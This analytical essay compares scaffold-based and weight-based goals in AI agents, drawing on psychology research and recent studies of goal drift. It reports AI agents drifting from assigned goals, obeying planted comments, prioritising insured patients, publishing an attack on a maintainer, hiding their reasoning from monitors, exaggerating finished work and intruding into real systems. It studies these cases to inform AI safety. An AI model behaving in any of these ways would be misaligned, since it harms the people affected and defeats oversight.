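The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that means often turn into ends. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, then becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A craftsman keeps doing careful work even when sloppy work would pay better. A professional hostess grows fond of a role she once found annoying, and is unhappy without it. Merton's officials, who came to value rules for their own sake, fit the same pattern.

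Allport was arguing against psychologists such as William McDougall, who held that all motives draw on a few inborn instincts. In McDougall's theory, the parental instinct motivates both a collector of ornaments and a philanthropist. McDougall objected that if practiced skills turned into motives, people would feel driven to walk and get dressed. Allport replied that a skill drives people only while it is imperfect. Toddlers stop walking for its own sake once they have mastered it, but musicians never finish learning. This answers the objection, though it doesn't explain why many people give up an instrument they play badly.

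Allport's experimental evidence resembles a removal test, except that researchers removed the original reason for an activity instead of a scaffold. In one study, rats scratched their ears because of an irritant, and they were still scratching a great deal a month later, though their ears had healed by then. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

These may be habits rather than goals. Someone with a goal looks for another route when the usual one is blocked, while someone acting from habit just repeats the same behavior. The sailor is a better example of a goal, because a sailor who has become a banker and misses the sea might buy a boat. But this example comes from everyday observation, not from a study.

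Money is a useful test case because nobody is born wanting it. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, point out that it has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short for people to have evolved an instinct for it. Their "Tool Theory" is that people want money only for what it buys. Their "Drug Theory" is that money triggers an older motive without delivering what that motive evolved to secure, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing nourishment.

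Tool Theory explains much, but not all, of what people do with money. During inflation, people respond partly to the number on a price or paycheck, not just to what the money will buy. Young adults in Britain thought money was an unsuitable present for their mothers, even though their mothers could have spent it on anything. Lea and Webley conclude that both theories are necessary, but grant that such oddities might each have a different explanation.

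Even in their Drug Theory, money acts on older instincts for trading and playing with objects rather than giving people a wholly new drive. The dispute is partly about the word "goal". Coins created a new goal if a goal is whatever a person pursues, but they may not have if it is the motive behind the pursuit. What people pursue matters more for coherence, because a miser and a big spender may share the same instincts and still do opposite things with $100.

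### When a score replaces a value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how a number can come to determine what someone pursues. He tells of a couple who wore step counters on a European vacation with friends. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals.

Nguyen calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are subtle or still forming, encounters a simplified version of them, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. Someone who counts steps to get healthier, and would stop counting if it didn't help, has not experienced value capture.

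Rankings of American law schools show why it is hard to identify capture. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that schools abandoned distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, to improve their rank. Administrators may have kept their old values but feared losing donations and applicants. Many prospective students, however, seemed to care about the rank itself. Nguyen counts the students as captured, though some were only responding to employers who cared about rank.

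Capture can make people more coherent. A couple who rank every outing by step count will rarely contradict themselves, but they might often do so if they weighed music against friendship and health. Nguyen accepts that captured values are clearer and more coherent, but thinks they fit the person less well. A climber who aims only for harder climbs may be miserable, as Nguyen was, and never discover the pleasure of moving gracefully on easier ones.

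### Inferring a goal from one's own past

A scaffold might also create goals by giving people a record of what they have done. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), suggests that people look at their past behavior, ask what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by it, and adopt the answer as a goal. For example, people who have agreed to display a small sign for a cause are much more likely to accept a big, ugly one later. They may have concluded from agreeing to the small sign that the cause matters to them.

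Benson-Tilsen admits that the idea is hard to test. Doing a good deed sometimes makes people feel free to do a bad one, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. It also doesn't predict which goal people will infer. For example, babies pay special attention to snakes, and an adult could take that interest to mean that snakes are dangerous or that they are good to eat.

Choice-blindness experiments test the central step by giving people a false record of their choices. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

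In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated this with 32 people in Singapore and measured whether their preferences changed. Each person chose one face from each of 20 pairs, and explained their real choice for five pairs and a swapped choice for another five. Participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time, but three-quarters of the participants had reported a swap by the time they had answered a general question about problems with the task.

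Participants then rated every face, and 25 rated them again about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| After choosing | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

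On the first day, the false record moved preferences in the direction Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis predicts. But on average, people still preferred the face they had really chosen, and two weeks later the effect had disappeared.

Political opinions are closer to goals than preferences for faces are. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered people's answers to questions about political issues. In their first experiment, with 140 participants, attitudes were still shifted a week later, and the shift was larger among people who had argued for the altered answer.

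Believing that the choice was theirs also seems to matter to people's preferences. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (2013) describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people "chose" between options they could not really see. They came to like the chosen option more, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

Together these results are good evidence that people's beliefs about their past choices can change what they like, but weaker evidence for the whole hypothesis. *The right face at the wrong place* (2023) lists other possible explanations, including better memory for things people think they chose. The experiments also don't show that anyone then pursued what they had come to like.

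### New goals or old drives

Someone who thinks scaffolds only serve existing drives can explain all these cases. The couple with step counters may want approval, the law students may want status, and the miser may want security. Lea and Webley treat the pursuit of money for status as an extended use of money as a tool. One essay on AI risk suggests that people copy their plans from others, but even then they may do so to be admired.

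Researchers could test such an explanation by removing the reward that satisfies the older drive. If walkers count steps to win approval, they should lose interest when nobody else can see the count. Benson-Tilsen likewise expects people who have really adopted a value to act on it when nobody is watching, while people who only want to seem to hold it have less reason to do so.

Another test would be to offer an easier way to satisfy the older drive. Suppose a law student could get the same job, salary and admiration by attending a lower-ranked school close to home. A student who still chose the higher-ranked school, and gave no other reason, would seem to want the rank itself.

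Researchers would need to name the drive before running the test. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could switch from approval to pride to security as each explanation failed, and no result could count against the theory. In Nguyen's nearest case, governments became eager to rise in a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, although it offered no concrete reward. But they may have wanted prestige, so even this case doesn't settle the question.

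### Swapping the model and swapping the goal

Experimenters can't give one person another person's drives, but they can easily change the model inside an agent's harness. The agent's goal is usually stated in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context window. A crossed test would first change the model while keeping the harness the same, then change the stated goal while keeping the model the same.

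Suppose two models manage a fund in which the most profitable companies also pollute the most. These imaginary figures show how much of the fund each model invests in polluters:

| | Prompt says to maximize profit | Prompt says to minimize emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 5% |
| Model B | 60% | 5% |

Changing the stated goal shifts model A's investments by 90 percentage points and model B's by 55. Changing the model shifts them by 35 points under the profit goal and not at all under the emissions goal. The prompt therefore probably accounts for most of the behavior, but something in model B's weights seems to make it less inclined to pursue profit.

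Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran an experiment much like this to study goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. They put four models, all now long out of date, in charge of a simulated fund for 30 quarters. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent received emails and news stories that favored the opposite goal, but none contained an order to switch.

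The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift almost disappeared for both goals.

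The stated goal largely determined what all four models did when the prompt was emphatic, but the choice of model mattered more when the prompt was weaker. The greater drift away from profit may mean the models already favored the environment, or only that the emails arguing for the environment were more persuasive.

This doesn't refute the view that scaffolds only serve existing drives. Developers had trained all four models to follow instructions, so the prompt may only have directed a disposition already in the weights. Adding a model without that training to the crossed test would show how much the result depends on it.

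### When a temporary goal takes over

Arike and colleagues also tested whether a means could become an end for an agent. They told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16.

Agents were more likely to hold on to shares they already owned in polluting companies than to buy new ones, which looks more like inertia than a new desire for profit. But when the switch was combined with pressure to keep seeking profit, GPT-4o mini usually misstated its goal at the end of the run, so the change was not limited to its shareholdings. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, though most of the supporting correlations they found were not statistically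 significant.

Newer models resist pressure better but can still pick up a goal from a false record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had several models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pursue the profit goal under pressure for 30 quarters and found almost no drift. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its actions in their context. This is much like choice blindness, because the record presents another agent's choices as the model's own. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to seeking profit.

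In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model seek profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that kept seeking profit may not have noticed the edit. Still, the result shows that an agent's past actions can outweigh its stated goal, so a crossed test should vary the record of past actions as well as the model and the prompt.

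### Helpfulness under an assigned goal

Developers also train models to be helpful, which can conflict with a goal such as profit. This seemed to happen when Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss to please customers. While designing their experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. For example, an email saying that the agent could help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand, though they didn't measure the difference.

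Menon and colleagues tested a more direct conflict by giving the agent a system prompt to maximize profit and then having a user tell it to minimize emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the profit goal in every run, but the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Menon and colleagues suggest that training to help users may be responsible, or that the models may have suspected a test.

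Other trained values can also interfere with an assigned goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 programming tasks per run, with a system prompt that favored one value over another. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. When the prompt required GPT-5 mini to pass on user records with names and other personal details, it complied if there were no such comments but almost always disobeyed if there were. When the prompt required it to protect privacy, comments against doing so had almost no effect. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, disobeyed the prompt to protect privacy when comments argued against it.

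The models evidently differ in which instructions they abandon, which suggests that the cause lies in their weights. But the comments in favor of privacy could warn of fines and legal action, and it is hard to write an equally serious comment against privacy. A model that obeyed the pro-privacy comments may have been doing what it thought the employer would now want.

Menon and colleagues also had models manage the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Staff messages urged the models to treat the sickest first, and critically ill patients could die while waiting. Most of the newer models still put insured patients first, so any training they had to avoid harm didn't override the prompt. They may have obeyed because they were trained to be helpful, since following a hospital's instructions is one way to help it. The same training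 could therefore explain why an agent adopts an assigned goal and why it abandons that goal when somebody else asks for help.

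## Whether coherence from scaffolds is safer than coherence in the weights

A hospital that uses an AI agent can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute, but changing what the model learned in training takes a developer and a lot of computing power. So if an agent gets its goals and plans mainly from text in its scaffold, people may find it easier to spot a dangerous goal and remove it. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that this makes language-model agents safer than other kinds of advanced AI.

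### Goals in plain English

One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents all ran on GPT-3.5. The harness stored each resident's background, observations and plans in ordinary sentences. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up one day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for votes. Anyone who opened Sam's file could see what Sam was trying to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think written goals like this help with three problems that arise when an AI learns its goals from rewards.

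One problem is a misspecified reward, which reinforces something other than what the designers want. Researchers once tried to teach an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The AI learned to flip the red brick over, which raised its underside without stacking anything. A designer can instead tell a language-model agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model has enough information about bricks to distinguish stacking from flipping.

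Even a well-chosen reward can teach a goal that generalizes wrongly. Another AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. A means had become an end, as with Allport's sailor. An agent whose written goal is to open chests can work out that it needs no more keys than there are chests.

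Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a written goal could still lead an agent astray in a truly new situation. In their example, an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, discovers an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms, and it might keep mining. They reply that a person might do the same, and that the agent would probably leave a readable account of its reasons.

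The last problem is uninterpretability, meaning that nobody can read off what a neural network will try to do from the numbers in it. We can't read a person's neurons either, but we predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires. A language-model agent stores something like beliefs and desires as sentences, so a person or a weaker AI can read them, look for dangerous plans, and stop the agent.

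Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this matters by adapting a 2021 calculation by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for many kinds of goals. Each probability below also assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
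|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than equally capable unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The two revised totals differ by a factor of almost 40 because they depend on how Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turn phrases like "very substantially" into numbers. The totals illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. Both are also calculated on the assumption that AGI will be built, so they leave out the possibility that better harnesses would bring it sooner.

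### What the model brings with it

People can read the files in an agent's harness, but they can't read the underlying model in the same way. Suppose someone asks an agent running on a future model, GPT-10, to organize a Valentine's Day party. If GPT-10 had a goal of its own, it might write a party plan that secretly served that goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model wouldn't know its answers were steering an agent. It also couldn't carry a scheme from one answer to the next without writing it in the agent's memory, where people could find it. An older, more trusted model could also check each plan.

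An early critic objected that developers would train some models specifically to act as agents, which would in effect tell the models how people were using them and bring back the risk of learning the wrong goal. Developers have since done much of this. They reward models for completing long tasks inside harnesses, and the models can learn to do what the harness used to do for them. An agent today therefore has both a written goal and whatever aims and habits it learned from its rewards. Writing the goal in English solves the problem of misspecified rewards only to the extent that the text controls what the agent does.

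We can also no longer assume that a model is unaware that it is acting in the world. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack to force the maintainer to accept it. The agent hid none of this, so the case doesn't refute the claim that hidden schemes are hard to store, but a readable plan is safer only if someone reads it before the agent acts.

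Another objection is that a written plan may not drive the agent's behavior. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions that hinted at a particular answer. The models sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because a harness wouldn't include such hints and they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

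Both replies look weaker now. An agent's context fills up with emails, web pages and records of past actions, and any of these can sway it, as happened with the drifting fund managers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that newer models trained to reason before answering also often used hints without mentioning them.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a weaker model could often catch a stronger one cheating at programming by reading its reasoning. But when they put too much training pressure on the stronger model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it. Reasoning seems most revealing when the model can't do a task without writing out the steps, and when nobody has trained it to make its reasoning look good.

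Agents' reports on their own finished work can also mislead. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says this is common on very hard tasks, although its author hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear, deliberate lies. Agents that cheated and exaggerated got less done, but their work looked better to reviewers. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. These are one author's observations, not results from a controlled experiment, but they suggest that a readable record can make an overseer too confident.

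The third objection is that people may choose competing agents over readable ones, which reduce risk only if they are used. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected people to prefer readable agents for their planning ability, ease of use and clear explanations. They admitted that agents trained by reinforcement learning might do better at tasks that require trial and error. A commenter on their 2023 post pointed out that human planners also draw on beliefs and desires they have never put into words, while a language-model agent would have only the written ones.

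Language-model agents did become the standard kind, but developers combined them with reinforcement learning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had also suggested that the safest path might be to keep a model like GPT-4 and improve only its memory and tools. Developers improved both, but they also kept replacing the model with stronger ones.

### One agent alone and the same model in a team

Harnesses can also divide a job among several agents, which could make each agent's part easier to check. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. They measured how well each result served a business goal and how ethical it was, but did not measure coherence directly.

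Ten of the tasks were requests to a consulting firm, based on cases where American agencies had punished companies for breaking the law. In the team, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and simulated the discussion. Seven AI models graded the proposals.

The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers. One team had to recommend news articles that would get the most views while avoiding misinformation, but the false articles tended to be more popular. The other team had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so treating fewer patients saved money but risked missing cases.

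*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, reports that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on average than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poor or from minority groups. In the published example, the single agent refused to exploit these customers and suggested clearer fees and lessons in managing money. The team proposed targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, getting borrowers to refinance every 18 months, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

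Across the ten consulting tasks, the teams scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earned top marks for ethics. Without the refusals the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals account for only about 22% of it. Even the 2.27-point gap may be overstated if single agents refused the worst requests, leaving only their answers to milder ones in the comparison.

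Human raters confirmed the pattern in a sample of 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so individual ratings are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How restraint gets lost between agents

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the work was divided. An agent that only had to project the bank's profits did so without considering whether the whole plan was acceptable. Other agents objected, but their teammates ignored their emails or stopped writing to them, so the final proposal drew mostly on agents that had gone along with the plan. In other cases, agents added a warning to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it. An agent working alone saw the whole request and nearly always considered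 the ethics.

One news project shows how a team can contradict itself. Its documentation promised to minimize misinformation, but a different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

At 90% confidence, the system gave an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 a priority of 0.90 and one with a score of 0.1 a priority of 0.34, so the code put the most dubious articles at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's 50 recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The instructions had set a limit of 5%, so both failed. The team's list attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million.

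The news team was incoherent because its code undid the commitments in its documentation. The consulting team pursued the bank's goal fairly steadily, even though some of its members objected. Dividing the work can therefore weaken restraint whether or not it makes the team more coherent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the more general point that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. Similarly, List and Pettit's three judges were inconsistent as a group even though each was consistent individually.

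Checks by other agents didn't solve the problem. Programmers in the software teams needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run existing tests without comparing the work with their own. In one run, a reviewer approved another agent's strategy that maximized misinformation, even though the reviewer had written a more balanced ranking method itself.

Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consulting firm, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, around a central agent, as equals or at random. No arrangement by itself produced a better combination of business and ethics scores either. The instructions to individual agents mattered more, and firms scored lower on ethics when more of their agents had orders to ignore it.

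The results varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps, but GPT-4.1 had none, because it scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams frequently did worse at business than a single agent.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams' business advantage in these tasks nearly disappeared too. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically both alone and in a team, so the gap remained.

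Changing the model thus had a larger effect than any new team structure. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training made the difference, but they didn't test this. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A readable belief that is false

A harness that people can read and the agent follows can still be dangerous if it contains a mistake. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. The models relied on this description and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

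Someone reading those instructions would have found an acceptable goal and a reassuring description of the situation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves hold that agents act on their beliefs as well as their desires, so people need to check both what the text in a harness tells the agent to do and whether that text is true. The false description doesn't fully excuse the models, because Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

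### How far good training carries over

Developers could try to avoid these weaknesses by training good conduct into the weights, but training may change behavior only in situations similar to those it covered. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpreting models at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often work only in narrow contexts.

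Some training does carry over widely. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from acting, the models' misconduct fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their behavior on the test but not in separate audits.

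Anthropic also had Claude search for ways to train away ten kinds of misconduct, including deception. The best methods worked on tests Claude hadn't seen during the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked with.

These results are compatible with Lindsey's warning, because how well training generalizes seems to depend on what it teaches. Practice at explaining why an act is wrong may help in more situations than practice at avoiding particular acts. But good results on unfamiliar tests can't show what a model will do in every real situation, and developers can't find out by reading the weights the way they would read a prompt.

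### Comparing text and weights

| | Scaffold | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read the text, but it may be false or may not guide the agent | People need tests and imperfect tools |
| Reversing a mistake | Usually a quick edit | Usually more training, which may have side effects |
| When someone removes the scaffold | The support disappears | What the model has learned remains |
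| Added capability | Can improve an existing model at once | Can improve the model in many harnesses |
| Control | The company or user running the agent, and sometimes outsiders | Mainly the developer, or anyone who can retrain a downloadable model |

Scaffolds are easier to inspect than weights, though this advantage may be shrinking. Shen and colleagues could find the exact emails and lines of code where their teams went wrong, which nobody could do with weights. But Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. His team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

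Changes to text are easier to reverse than changes to weights, but also only while the behavior still depends on the text. If developers have trained a model on its behavior under a prompt, it may behave much the same after they delete the prompt. Neither editing the text nor training the model further can undo what an agent has already done, such as publishing an attack on someone.

Removing a scaffold can make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on what the scaffold was doing. If a task list lets an agent pursue a harmful plan for days, removing the list should make the agent less dangerous. But an agent kept from deceiving customers only by a written rule becomes more dangerous if someone deletes the rule or it drops out of the context window.

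Shen and colleagues tested restraint in the weights by telling agents they could ignore ethics. In the sepsis task, single agents still refused to discharge patients when this would endanger their lives, while teams were more willing to put savings first. In the news task, the same kind of instruction could lead even single agents to recommend misinformation. So the weights can preserve some kinds of restraint, but not all, when agents are told they can ignore ethics.

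As Sohl-Dickstein's formula implies, a scaffold that makes an agent more coherent can also make it more capable of harm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favor language-model agents only if people are going to build agents anyway, and they don't recommend making agents more capable in general. Changes to the weights can add capability too, so this risk is a reason to test the whole running agent after any change to the scaffold or the weights.

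Control over a harness is usually spread among more people than control over the weights. A hospital can correct a bad rule without waiting for the developer, but it can also write one that puts insured patients first. An outsider may influence the agent through an email, and an agent that keeps notes can change part of its own harness. Training lets the developer set limits that are harder for a hospital to remove, but a developer's mistake in training affects every customer.

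A developer could put basic restraint in the weights and leave each task's goal in the harness. A hospital could then read and change the agent's goal without having to supply all of its ethics. The restraint would still have to carry over from training to the hospital, and an objection from one agent in a team would have to reach whoever makes the final decision.
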